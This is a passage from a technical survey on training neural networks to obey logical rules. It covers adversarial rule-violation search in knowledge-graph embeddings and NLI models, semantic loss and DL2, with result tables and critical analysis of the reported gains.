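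Under ComplEx in the cube, the worst loss for "b implies r" is zero only if every real part of r is at least as large as that of b and the imaginary parts are equal. For the rule that a relation is symmetric, the worst loss is twice the sum of the absolute imaginary parts. The one-component relation 0.2 + 0.7i gives 1.4, the gap between the scores of 0.7 and −0.7 in the earlier example. Training on this loss shrinks the imaginary part, which makes the model less able to tell the two directions apart. Under DistMult, the symmetry loss is always zero.

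The formulas cover symmetry and implications from one relation to another, with the entities in the same or the opposite order. Minervini and colleagues give no formula for transitivity, which still needs the iterative search.

The formulas also avoid the hinge loss's vanishing gradient, which can stop a search before it finds the worst case. In the example with d = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), suppose a search for violations of the converse rule starts with both vectors at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The rule holds there, so the gradient is zero and the search never reaches the violation of 0.2 at (0, 1, 0).

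### Tests on artificial facts

Minervini and colleagues first tested which kinds of rule the method can teach. They randomly assigned relations to pairs drawn from 30 artificial entities, which gave about 135 training facts involving 15 relations. They then made up ten rules of one type and applied them together. The training facts contained no evidence for these rules. The test set paired each fact that followed from the rules with one false fact.

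The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over ten runs with entity vectors in the unit cube. The area is 100 when every true fact ranks above every false one. Half of the test facts were true, so a random ranking would score about 50.

| Rule | DistMult without rules | DistMult with rules | ComplEx without rules | ComplEx with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(X, Y) implies r(Y, X) | 96.0 | 95.9 | 45.0 | 90.6 |
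| r(X, Y) implies s(X, Y) | 59.2 | 86.3 | 60.8 | 85.8 |
| r(X, Y) implies s(Y, X) | 59.6 | 76.6 | 54.7 | 87.5 |
| r(X, Y) and r(Y, Z) imply r(X, Z) | 45.0 | 65.9 | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| r(X, Y) and s(Y, Z) imply t(X, Z) | 41.9 | 44.9 | 39.1 | 40.3 |

The method worked well for rules with one relation in the body, except for symmetry under DistMult, where no improvement was possible. Transitivity improved but remained far from reliable. Scores for rules that chain two different relations into a third stayed below those of a random ranking. They were somewhat higher on the sphere, at 49.8 for DistMult and 45.4 for ComplEx, but still no better than chance. The method can be applied to such rules, but these runs give little evidence that the models learned them.

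Training with the closed-form losses took about a fifth of the time that it did with the search. In the cube, they scored close to the search for implications on the same pair, at 85.0 for DistMult and 83.6 for ComplEx. On the sphere, they did worse than the search, scoring 69.5 against 79.2 for the same implications under DistMult. Minervini and colleagues attribute this to the sphere's symmetry, which makes it unsuitable for one-way rules. In these runs the search took a single step from the vectors of random entities, so it probably enforced the two-way penalty less strictly than the closed-form losses did.

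A one-step search is also not very different from random sampling. The paper does not test the same predictor trained on the same rules with randomly drawn entities, so its results show the effect of adding rules to a predictor but not how much of that effect depends on the search.

### Results on Freebase and WordNet

The main test used FB122, a part of the Freebase knowledge graph about people, places and sports. It has 9,738 entities, 122 relations and 91,638 training facts. The developers of KALE, the earlier rule-based system that samples random entities, had released rules for FB122. One of them infers a person's language from their nationality and the official language of that country. Of the 11,243 test facts, 6,186 follow from the rules by deduction and 5,057 do not.

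For each test fact, the evaluation hides one entity and ranks all entities as replacements, except those that would produce another known fact. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct entity, so second place counts as 0.5. Hits@10 is the percentage of cases in which the correct entity is among the first ten. KALE builds on TransE, the model in the first row of the table. "Closed form" means that the formula replaced the search.

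| Model | Reciprocal rank, facts that follow from the rules | Reciprocal rank, other facts | Reciprocal rank, all facts | Hits@10, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.630 | 0.296 | 0.480 | 70.2 |
| KALE, rules applied before training | 0.713 | 0.291 | 0.523 | 71.8 |
| KALE, facts and rules trained jointly | 0.684 | 0.325 | 0.523 | 72.8 |
| DistMult | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.628 | 72.9 |
| DistMult with ASR | 0.948 | 0.330 | 0.675 | 75.2 |
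| DistMult with ASR, closed form | 0.933 | 0.337 | 0.669 | 75.1 |
| ComplEx | 0.887 | 0.329 | 0.641 | 71.9 |
| ComplEx with ASR | 0.984 | 0.338 | 0.698 | 75.7 |
| ComplEx with ASR, closed form | 0.954 | 0.339 | 0.680 | 75.6 |

The rules raised ComplEx's overall score from 0.641 to 0.698. On facts that follow from the rules, the score rose from 0.887 to 0.984, so the correct entity almost always came first. On the other facts it rose only from 0.329 to 0.338, and Hits@10 fell slightly, from 46.2% to 45.9%. More than nine tenths of the overall gain therefore came from facts that a program could have deduced from the rules and the known facts without a neural network. The experiment is good evidence that the predictor learned the rules, but much weaker evidence that learning them improved its other answers, especially as Minervini and colleagues report no variation between training runs.

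The rules made almost no difference, however, on WN18, a graph of relations between word senses from WordNet. With the full 141,442 training facts, ComplEx scored 0.942 both with and without rules, and DistMult went from 0.850 to 0.851. On the facts that follow from the rules, ComplEx scored 0.996 even without using the rules in training. Minervini and colleagues suggest that the models had enough data to learn the rules by themselves. The structure of the dataset supports this explanation. According to *LineaRE* (2020), a paper on another link predictor, success on WN18 depends mainly on recognising symmetric relations and pairs of inverse relations, such as "has part" and "part of".

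To make the rules more useful, Minervini and colleagues repeated the WN18 experiment with only a sample of the training facts whose relation appears in the head of a rule. With 20% of these facts, ASR raised ComplEx's score from 0.356 to 0.366. The gain was 0.005 with 30%, 0.004 with 40% and 0.002 with 50%. The gains shrink as data increase, as expected if rules compensate for missing data, but even the largest is small. They conclude that rules help especially when training data are limited. However, their largest gain on real-world data came from FB122 with its full training set.

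### The comparison with KALE

ASR with ComplEx scored 0.698 on FB122, 0.175 higher than KALE's 0.523. About two thirds of this lead did not come from the rules, because ComplEx without rules already scored 0.641. Minervini and colleagues therefore also compare relative gains. They state that ASR improves DistMult and ComplEx by a larger proportion than KALE improves TransE, but their figures only partly support this. The table uses the better of KALE's two variants for each measure.

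| Measure on all FB122 test facts | KALE over TransE | ASR over DistMult | ASR over ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reciprocal rank | 9.0% | 7.5% | 8.9% |
| Hits@3 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Hits@10 | 3.7% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The claim holds for ComplEx on Hits@3 and Hits@10. On mean reciprocal rank, KALE and ASR with ComplEx both gain about 9%, and DistMult gains less. The claim fails on WN18, because KALE raised TransE from 0.453 to 0.662 while ASR changed almost nothing.

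Relative gains are a poor way to compare methods whose starting points differ this much. A reciprocal rank cannot exceed 1, so a weak model has more room to improve. On the FB122 facts that follow from the rules, KALE's best variant gained 13% and ASR with ComplEx gained 11%. But KALE closed only 22% of the gap between its base model and a perfect score, while ASR closed 86%. Minervini and colleagues also copied the figures for TransE and KALE from the KALE paper but tuned their own models. A fair test of the two ways of using rules would apply both to the same base model.

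### What later work kept

Later methods for knowledge graphs mostly kept the idea of constraining relation vectors and dropped the search. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints*, objected that ASR accepts only strict rules, which usually take a lot of effort to write. They used a program to extract rules from the training facts and gave each a confidence, since a person born in a country usually, but not always, has its nationality. They kept ComplEx and the unit cube. For each rule "b implies r" with confidence λ, they added a loss very similar to the closed-form one:

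λ · [ Σᵢ max(0, Re bᵢ − Re rᵢ) + Σᵢ (Im bᵢ − Im rᵢ)² ]

Re and Im are the real and imaginary parts. The program found 535 such rules in FB15K, a larger part of Freebase, and 17 in WN18. *Knowledge Reasoning via Jointly Modeling Knowledge Graphs and Soft Rules* (2023) lists a mean reciprocal rank on FB15K of 0.627 for plain ComplEx, 0.727 with entity vectors restricted to the cube, and 0.801 with both the cube and the rules. More than half of the improvement came from the cube, much as in the earlier experiment by Demeester and colleagues. The approach of Ding and colleagues covers only rules in which one relation implies another, but a successor called SLRE extended it to longer chains, according to the survey *Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Logics and Embeddings* (2022).

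Other researchers went back to applying rules to real entities. *Iteratively Learning Embeddings and Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2019) considers either constraining relation vectors or replacing a rule's variables with entities, and chooses the second to learn more about entities with few known facts. ASR's rule loss cannot change entity vectors, so it cannot directly place a little-known entity more accurately. *LogicENN* (2019) also scores rules on real entities and averages the penalty over a rule's groundings. In another part of training, it concentrates on difficult cases by giving more weight to false facts that the model scores highly, but these are single facts, not rule violations. *TransINT* (2020) builds implications into the model's geometry by representing them as intersections of linear subspaces. Minervini and Riedel applied the search for violations to sentences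 in 2018.

*Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019) used a neural theorem prover that learns rules instead of being given them. The prover works backwards from a query, searching for facts and rules whose vectors resemble those of the statement it needs to prove. It learns rules by filling in templates such as "p(X, Y) follows from q(X, Z) and r(Z, Y)". Without access to FB122's 47 rules, it scored 0.977 on the facts that follow from them, close to ASR's 0.984 with the rules. It learned, for example, that marriage is symmetric and that "children" is the inverse of "parents". On the remaining facts it scored 0.313, below plain ComplEx. A model that learned rules from the data could thus achieve most of what ASR gained from the supplied rules on FB122.

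*RulE* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives each rule its own vector, computes a confidence from that vector, and then applies the rule softly when making predictions. More recent papers focus on finding better rules. *SLogic* (2025) learns rules for filling gaps in a graph, and *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) generates rules whose bodies contain branches and cycles as well as simple chains.

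Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, question the benefit of working through relation vectors alone. TransE, for example, represents a relation as a shift from one entity's vector to another's. If x + r₁ = y, y + r₂ = z and x + r₃ = z for one set of entities, then r₁ + r₂ = r₃. This equation contains no entities, so the model must predict r₃ for every chain of r₁ and r₂ in the graph. One of their Freebase examples is "if a film's writer acted in a second film, the second film is the first film's prequel", which is true of a few films but false in general.

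Their alternative represents each relation mainly by a full matrix, so one example constrains the matrices only in the direction of one entity's vector. With vectors of length n, a pattern becomes universal only after it has held for n + 1 linearly independent entities. To test this, they compared the average distance that models assign to true and false conclusions of such local patterns. A ratio of 1 means that a model does not distinguish them, and lower is better. Four older models scored between 0.910 and 0.927, and the new one scored 0.869, so the problem shrank but remained. For a rule without exceptions, such as the transitivity of IS-A, this universal effect is the goal of ASR. Rules extracted from data often do have exceptions, and for them the same effect can spread an error across the whole graph.

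## Sentences that break the rules of entailment, 2018

In 2018, Minervini and Riedel extended the search for rule violations from knowledge graphs to text. The 2017 search could move an invented entity's vector a small step in any direction. Text is discrete, so a small step away from the vector for "dog" usually doesn't reach the vector of another word. They therefore searched by editing real sentences and used a language model to discard implausible results.

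In natural language inference, the first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" that it is definitely not true, and "neutral" that it might be true. The SNLI dataset has about 570,000 labelled pairs. According to *Breaking NLI Systems* (2018), the premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. The workers were told to assume that both sentences describe the same event. The symmetry of contradiction depends on this assumption. "A man in a suit walks through a train station" and "Two boys ride skateboard" could both be true on the same afternoon, but they count as a contradiction in SNLI because they do not describe the same event.

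### Five rules for three labels

Minervini and Riedel wrote down five rules that the labels should obey, whatever the sentences A, B and C say:

1. A entails A (reflexivity).
2. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A (symmetry of contradiction).
3. If A entails B, then B does not contradict A.
4. If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A.
5. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C (transitivity).

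For example, "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays with a ball", which entails "The girl plays", so the first sentence must entail the last. The rules leave out some logical requirements, such as that A must contradict C if A entails B and B contradicts C.

Each rule uses the hinge loss described earlier. Reflexivity has no "if" part, so its body has probability 1 and its loss is 1 minus the probability that A entails A.

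The third and fourth rules, which exclude certain combinations of labels, follow from symmetry. A network gives each ordered pair exactly one label. If it labels "A, B" as entailment or neutral, it does not label that pair as a contradiction, and symmetry then forbids a contradiction for "B, A" as well. The losses are related in the same way. If "not" means 1 minus the probability, the loss for the third rule is positive when P(A entails B) + P(B contradicts A) is greater than 1. The probabilities of the three labels add up to 1, so P(A entails B) is at most 1 − P(A contradicts B), and therefore:

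P(A entails B) + P(B contradicts A) − 1 ≤ P(B contradicts A) − P(A contradicts B)

The right-hand side is the symmetry loss with the sentences swapped. Suppose a network gives "A, B" probabilities of 0.7 for entailment, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, and gives "B, A" a probability of 0.9 for contradiction. The loss is then 0.6 for the third rule, 0.1 for the fourth and 0.8 for symmetry. The exclusion rules only add weight to violations that symmetry already forbids.

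### Editing sentences until a rule breaks

The search has four steps:

1. It takes seed sentences from the training set or samples them from the language model.
2. It makes variants of them by changing one word, deleting a branch of a sentence's parse tree, or inserting a branch from another sentence. A parse tree represents grammatical structure, and a branch is typically a phrase such as "with a red ball".
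3. It discards variants that the language model rates as too improbable.
4. It keeps the variants with the highest rule loss.

The search changes sentences at random, without using gradients, and ranks the results, so the "worst" sentences are only the worst of the candidates it generated. The edits may change a sentence's meaning, unlike the tiny alterations in adversarial images, but this isn't a problem because the rules hold for any sentences.

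The filter in the third step relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, averaged over its words. If a model gives a four-word sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is 10. If an edit lowers the probability to 1 in 100 million, the perplexity rises to 100. The filter should keep sentences with low perplexity, but the preprint of the paper prints the condition the wrong way round:

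log p(S) ≤ τ

Here p(S) is the probability of the sentences under the language model and τ is a positive threshold. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so this condition, taken literally, would accept every sentence. A negative threshold would keep improbable sentences and reject plausible ones. Minervini and Riedel write that perplexity must stay below the threshold, which requires a lower bound on log p(S), so the error appears to be notational.

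One search began with the sentences "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". The DAM network's predictions for the two orders agreed almost perfectly, with a rule loss of 0.01. The search then replaced "pushing" with "carrying" in the second sentence, and the rule loss rose to 0.92. DAM gave a probability of 0.72 to a label other than contradiction when the bed sentence was the premise, but predicted a contradiction with a probability of 0.93 when the order was reversed. Minervini and Riedel take this as a sign that the network lacks common-sense knowledge of how pushing relates to carrying.

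Another example shows how a violation can mislead training. The search started with "A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman" and two copies of "A male is getting a drink of water", and changed "male" to "man" in one copy. DAM predicted that the boy sentence entails the "male" sentence (0.96) and that the "male" sentence entails the "man" sentence (0.93), but it broke transitivity by not predicting that the boy sentence entails the "man" sentence. The mistake is the second prediction, which is in the body of the rule, since a male who is drinking may be a boy. DAM's rejection of the conclusion was correct. The gradient of the hinge loss lowers the probability of the weakest part of the body, which here happens to be the mistaken one, but with equal weight it also raises the probability that a boy drinking entails a man drinking.

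The language model also failed to filter out some odd sentences, such as "The riding bicycles are on a road". A violation on such a sentence still counts, but it is weaker evidence of how the network handles ordinary English.

### How often the networks broke the rules

Before training with the rules, Minervini and Riedel counted violations by three networks on the 549,367 sentence pairs in the SNLI training set. cBiLSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word. DAM matches the words of one sentence with those of the other, and ESIM combines both approaches. The table shows how often each network broke a rule when the rule's "if" part held. It omits transitivity, which involves three sentences.

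| Rule | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A entails A | 23.76% | 0.09% | 1.00% |
| If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A | 46.17% | 16.70% | 9.84% |
| If A entails B, then B does not contradict A | 12.29% | 5.92% | 3.23% |
| If A is neutral towards B, then B does not contradict A | 18.91% | 16.32% | 10.08% |

cBiLSTM failed to recognise that a sentence entails itself in almost a quarter of cases. DAM and ESIM rarely made this mistake, plausibly because they compare the sentences word by word and identical sentences match perfectly.

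The other three rows measure the same inconsistency, in which a network predicts a contradiction in one order but not the other. The symmetry row counts pairs where it does so only in the dataset's order, and the two rows below count pairs where it does so only in the reverse order. The underlying counts add up to 25.2% of all training pairs for cBiLSTM, 12.7% for DAM and 7.5% for ESIM. If the true labels obey the rules, DAM made at least one error on each of its 69,914 inconsistent pairs.

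DAM made some of these errors with high confidence. For "Man sitting at a computer" and "The man is not outside running", it predicted entailment in one order and contradiction in the other, each with a probability that rounds to 1. Minervini and Riedel noticed that inconsistencies were often related to sentence length. DAM tended to predict that a longer sentence, which is usually more specific, entails a shorter one.

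### Training on the edited sentences

Minervini and Riedel fine-tuned each of the trained networks for ten more passes through the data. For every batch, the search generated new sets of sentences that broke the rules. They then took a gradient step to reduce the ordinary loss on the batch plus λ times the rule loss on those sets, trying values of λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. The rule loss could change any of the network's parameters, not only the relation vectors as in the 2017 method.

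The fine-tuned networks broke the rules far less often on the SNLI test set, and their accuracy there hardly changed. The table gives these results and those for MultiNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of writing.

| Network | SNLI, before | SNLI, after | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99% | 81.12% | 63.95% | 66.68% |
| DAM | 86.29% | 86.43% | 73.28% | 73.51% |
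| ESIM | 87.25% | 87.55% | 75.22% | 75.80% |

ESIM's gain on SNLI is the largest of the three at 0.30 percentage points, or about 30 of the roughly 10,000 test pairs. The only sizeable gain is cBiLSTM's 2.73 points on MultiNLI. Minervini and Riedel do not say whether the networks in the "before" columns also received ten extra passes, so longer training could explain part of that gain. The stable accuracy rules out one kind of vacuous satisfaction (meeting an "if ... then" rule by making the "if" part false), because a network that had stopped predicting contradictions would have misclassified about a third of the SNLI test pairs.

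### The most inconsistent test pairs

Minervini and Riedel also built nine harder test sets. For each of the three networks, they computed the rule loss of every SNLI test pair in both orders, using all the rules except transitivity. They selected the 100, 500 and 1,000 pairs with the highest totals and included each pair in both orders. They kept SNLI's label for the original order and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. For instance, "Two people are surfing in the ocean" entails "There are people outside", but the reversed pair is neutral. These sets are called adversarial, but they contain only unedited SNLI sentences.

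The next table gives accuracy on the 100-pair sets before and after training with the rules.

| Network | Pairs selected with DAM | Pairs selected with ESIM | Pairs selected with cBiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 47.40% → 83.33% | 55.73% → 71.35% | 81.50% → 93.00% |
| ESIM | 72.40% → 89.06% | 52.08% → 78.12% | 87.00% → 96.50% |
| cBiLSTM | 56.25% → 85.42% | 47.92% → 73.96% | 51.50% → 92.50% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of 79.6%, is cBiLSTM's rise from 51.50% to 92.50% on the pairs selected using cBiLSTM itself. The sets are small. DAM's percentages on its own set are consistent with 192 labelled items, of which it classified 91 correctly before adversarial training and 160 after.

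The low starting scores are largely a product of the selection. If a network predicts a contradiction in only one order and the true labels obey the rules, it gets at least one of the two orders wrong. A set made up entirely of such pairs therefore limits the network to about 50%, however accurate it is elsewhere. All three networks scored close to 50% on their own sets. (Scores slightly above 50% are possible, because the selection also counted failures of reflexivity and human labels may not always obey the rules.)

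The selection also exaggerates the improvement. It picks out one network's worst pairs, and almost any change to that network would remove some of those errors. ESIM scored 72.40% on DAM's worst pairs without any training on rules. A second copy of DAM, trained on the same data from a different random start, would probably also have scored above 47.40%, but the experiment did not include one. Training also reduces the same rule loss that was used to select the test pairs, so some improvement on them was to be expected.

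However, accuracy was measured against human labels, so the gain shows more than a lower rule loss. A network can remove an inconsistency by correcting the wrong prediction or by making the right one wrong. If it did each equally often, about half the pairs would be right in both orders and the rest wrong in both, and accuracy would stay near 50%. DAM's accuracy rose to 83.33%, so it mostly corrected the wrong prediction. The rules don't identify which prediction is wrong, but the labelled data probably kept the predictions for the original order stable. The networks were already fairly accurate in that order, so the rule loss mainly changed the predictions for the reversed pairs, which were not in the training data.

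The sets selected with a different network give better evidence, because the selection did not target the errors of the network under test. Accuracy rose by 9.5 to 29.2 points on all six combinations in the table, compared with 26.0 to 41.0 points on a network's own set. The training therefore helped with reversed pairs in general, though probably by less than the headline figure suggests.

The gains were also smaller on larger sets. On the pairs selected with ESIM, ESIM gained 26.0 points on the 100-pair set but only 12.5 on the 1,000-pair set, from 60.78% to 73.32%. ESIM was inconsistent on 7.5% of the training pairs. At that rate, it would be inconsistent on only about 750 test pairs, so the 1,000-pair set must include many pairs on which it was already consistent.

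Minervini and Riedel conclude that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but the table supports this only for transfer from stronger networks to weaker ones. Pairs selected with ESIM were hard for every network, and cBiLSTM, the weakest, scored even lower on them than ESIM did. But on the pairs selected with cBiLSTM, DAM scored 81.50% and ESIM 87.00%, close to their accuracy on the full test set, so the stronger networks did not share most of cBiLSTM's failures.

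None of these results isolates the effect of the search. Searching is valuable in a knowledge graph because a random grounding rarely breaks a rule. In SNLI, however, DAM contradicted itself on about one in eight ordinary training pairs, so applying the rule loss to unedited pairs in both orders would have produced many useful updates. An even simpler method is to reverse every pair labelled as a contradiction and add it to the training set with the same label. Minervini and Riedel tested neither method, so their experiments show that training with the rules helped, but not that the edited sentences were necessary.

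### Why ordinary accuracy barely moved

The SNLI test set does not cover reversed pairs, but a rule could still improve predictions on the original pairs by teaching the network more about what sentences mean. Minervini and Riedel suggest that this did not happen because networks' near-human scores may come from annotation artefacts, the regularities in annotators' writing.

Other researchers had found strong evidence of such patterns. As *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) recounts, networks given only the hypothesis reached up to 67% accuracy on SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Without the premise, they could not have compared the two sentences.

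Artefacts could also explain the broken symmetry. If "not" in a hypothesis usually signals a contradiction, a network can use the word as a shortcut. Exchanging the sentences moves the word into the premise, where the shortcut no longer works. DAM predicted a contradiction in only one order for "A woman dressed in green is rollerskating outside at an event" and "A woman dressed in green is not rollerskating", as a network using this shortcut would. The shortcut helps on the standard test set because the same crowd-writing process produced the test hypotheses. A network that followed the symmetry rule instead would gain little accuracy there and might even lose some. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly, for example by measuring how much the fine-tuned networks still relied on the hypothesis.

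In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) found a related weakness in several leading networks that standard evaluation did not reveal. The networks relied too heavily on the meanings of individual words and failed to use how a sentence combines them. So if a network's SNLI score stays the same after training with the rules, that is weak evidence that it learned nothing from them.

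All three networks are now of historical interest. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, also from 2018, already credits a pretrained transformer with the best results on SNLI. The violation rates come from small networks trained mainly on one dataset, so they are weak evidence about current language models. Since 2019, researchers have used other methods to measure and train consistency in language models.

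## Turning logical formulas into loss functions, 2018–2025

In all of Minervini and Riedel's rules, one or more predictions imply another, and the hinge loss was enough to score them. Other useful rules do not fit this form, such as the rule that a classifier should choose exactly one class for each image, or that the roads a route planner selects should form a path. From 2018, researchers developed more general ways to translate logical formulas into rule losses.

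### The probability that a formula holds

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat each output of a network as the probability that a separate coin lands on "true". Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the coins, tossed independently, satisfy the formula. For "exactly one of three outputs is true", three results satisfy the formula, so:

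semantic loss = −log[ p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + (1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₃) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃ ]

If the outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.504 + 0.054 + 0.024 = 0.582 and the loss is 0.54. If they are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the sum is 0.906 and the loss is 0.10. A descent step from the first set raises the 0.7 and lowers the other two. The loss needs no label, so it can be used on unlabelled images, but it pushes the network towards the class it already scores highest, whether or not that class is correct.

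Two formulas that are true in the same cases have the same semantic loss, even if they are written differently. Computing this loss directly takes a lot of computation because n outputs have 2ⁿ possible combinations. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, then replace "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. This gives the right probability only if the inputs to each "and" share no variables and no two inputs to an "or" can be true together. Once such a circuit exists, computing the loss and its gradient takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For some formulas, however, building the circuit is intractable in theory.

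On MNIST with only 100 labelled images, semantic loss raised a network's average accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. Entropy regularisation, an older method that rewards confident predictions without using a logical formula, achieved most of this gain, reaching 96.27%. With labels for all the training images, semantic loss made almost no difference (99.34% without it and 99.36% with it).

Semantic loss had a larger effect with more complex formulas, even when the training data was fully labeled. In one task, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path between two points on a small grid, and the formula required the marked edges to form a valid path. In another, it had to rank four kinds of sushi by a person's preferences, and the formula required a valid ranking. The table gives test results without and with semantic loss.

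| Task | Individual outputs correct | Entire answer correct | Formula satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 85.91% → 83.14% | 5.62% → 28.51% | 6.99% → 69.89% |
| Sushi ranking | 75.78% → 72.43% | 1.01% → 13.59% | 2.72% → 55.28% |

With semantic loss, the network produced far more valid paths, but only about 41% of them were correct, compared with about 80% without it. The formula defines what counts as a path but doesn't require the path to be the shortest.

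### DL2: a loss of zero means true

Semantic loss applies to outputs that stand for true or false. It cannot directly express "the score for truck exceeds the score for dog", because that compares two numbers. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, build their formulas from such comparisons. DL2 translates each formula into a loss that is never negative:

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
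| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a ≠ b | a positive constant if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| F and G | loss of F + loss of G |
| F or G | loss of F × loss of G |

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero if any of them is. The loss is therefore zero exactly when the formula is true. DL2 has no arithmetic operation for "not", so it rewrites the formula until "not" applies only to comparisons. For example, "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a", which is equivalent to "b ≤ a and b ≠ a". It also rewrites "if F then G" as "not F, or G".

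The product can make the gradient for "or" very weak. Suppose a score of 1.0 must be no higher than at least one of four other scores, which are currently 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. The gaps are 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, so the DL2 loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006. An alternative is to use the smallest gap, which gives 0.1. Both losses reach zero when any one gap closes, but their gradients differ:

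| Score | Gradient of the DL2 loss | Gradient of the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (must come down) | 0.107 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.015 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.012 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.060 | −1 |
| 0.7 | −0.020 | 0 |

DL2 adjusts all five scores and gives most weight to the alternative closest to being satisfied. The smallest gap depends only on that alternative, but its gradient for the first score is more than nine times as large. Adding more alternatives with gaps below 1 weakens the DL2 gradient further. The DL2 loss is also more sensitive to the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten would increase the smallest gap from 0.1 to 1, but the DL2 loss from 0.006 to 60.

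### DL2's search for counterexamples

DL2 is also an adversarial method. Fischer and colleagues point out that earlier methods for training on inputs outside the dataset, including that of Minervini and colleagues, suited only particular rules or kinds of network. DL2 accepts any formula in its language that must hold for every input in a region. For each batch, it alternates a PGD search with a weight update.

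The search minimises the loss of the negated formula instead of maximising the loss of the formula itself. This helps with the vanishing gradient described earlier, so the search is better at finding a violation, though worse at finding the largest one. In the toy example at the start, the body must not outscore the head, and a search from (0.45, 0.28) could not move because the rule already held there. The negated rule, "the head scores lower than the body", has a loss of 0.56 − 0.45 = 0.11 at that point, and its gradient leads towards a violation. One step of size 0.06 reaches (0.51, 0.22), where the body scores 0.51 and the head 0.44. The negated rule is now true and its loss is zero, so the search stops at a violation of 0.07 and misses the violation of 0.40 in the corner.

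In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) object that DL2 handles "for every input" through the search rather than within its logic. They define a common language that includes such statements and can express several existing logics.

Fischer and colleagues tested several rules on image classifiers with fully labelled data. The robustness rule requires the correct class to keep a high probability when the pixels change slightly. The Lipschitz rule limits how much the outputs for two inputs may differ, relative to the distance between the inputs. The similarity rule requires an image labelled "car" to score higher for "truck" than for "dog", and sets similar requirements for other classes. The segment rule requires an image between two others to have outputs between theirs. The table compares training on labels alone with training on labels and the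 rule. The last column shows the share of test cases in which the search found no violation.

| Rule and dataset | Prediction accuracy | Rule satisfied under search |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, CIFAR-10 | 92.18% → 92.18% | 0.00% → 99.95% |
| Lipschitz, MNIST | 99.62% → 99.56% | 0.00% → 100.00% |
| Lipschitz, Fashion-MNIST | 92.79% → 81.10% | 0.00% → 98.64% |
| Similarity, CIFAR-10 | 91.89% → 88.99% | 50.47% → 99.42% |
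| Segment, MNIST | 98.27% → 97.60% | 17.58% → 42.19% |
| Segment, Fashion-MNIST | 88.58% → 87.77% | 21.24% → 53.16% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The robustness result is questionable because the network kept all of its accuracy and almost never broke the rule, even though each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 teacher in the distillation experiments classified only 44.46% of images correctly under attack. The search in DL2's training took 7 steps on CIFAR-10, so the network may have learned to resist a weak search without becoming robust.

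The search also slows training by a factor of about ten, Fischer and colleagues estimate, compared with about two for rules that they check only on training data. The slowest case was robustness on MNIST, where a pass through the data took 866 seconds instead of 14.

### DL2 with few or no labels

Two further experiments used DL2 losses without a search. The semi-supervised one used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups. The "people" group, for example, contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The rule requires every group's probability to be either very small or very large:

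(p_people < ε or p_people > 1 − ε) and … and (p_trees < ε or p_trees > 1 − ε)

This rule allows a network to confuse a boy with a man, but not to assign substantial probability to both "boy" and "bicycle" for the same image. Fischer and colleagues used labels for 20% of the training images and applied the rule to another 60% without labels. The rule raised accuracy from 45.20% to 47.40% and the share of test images that satisfied it from 74.80% to 90.85%.

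Translating "or" as a product means that a completely undecided network gets no training signal from this part of the rule. If ε is 0.05 and the people group has a probability of 0.6, the loss is (0.6 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.6) ≈ 0.19, and a descent step raises the probability. At exactly 0.5, the gradient is zero because the contributions of the two factors cancel.

In the unsupervised experiment, a network predicted the distance from one vertex of a graph to each of the others. It learned from a formula that describes these distances, without seeing any correct ones. The formula requires, for example, that the starting vertex has distance 0 and that moving along an edge adds at most 1. On graphs with 15 vertices, the mean squared error was 0.103, close to the 0.090 of a network trained on correct answers. Always predicting a distance of 1 gave an error of 0.668. The formula nearly replaced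 the labels because it determines the answer almost completely, whereas the CIFAR-100 rule leaves open which group is correct.

### Fuzzy logics

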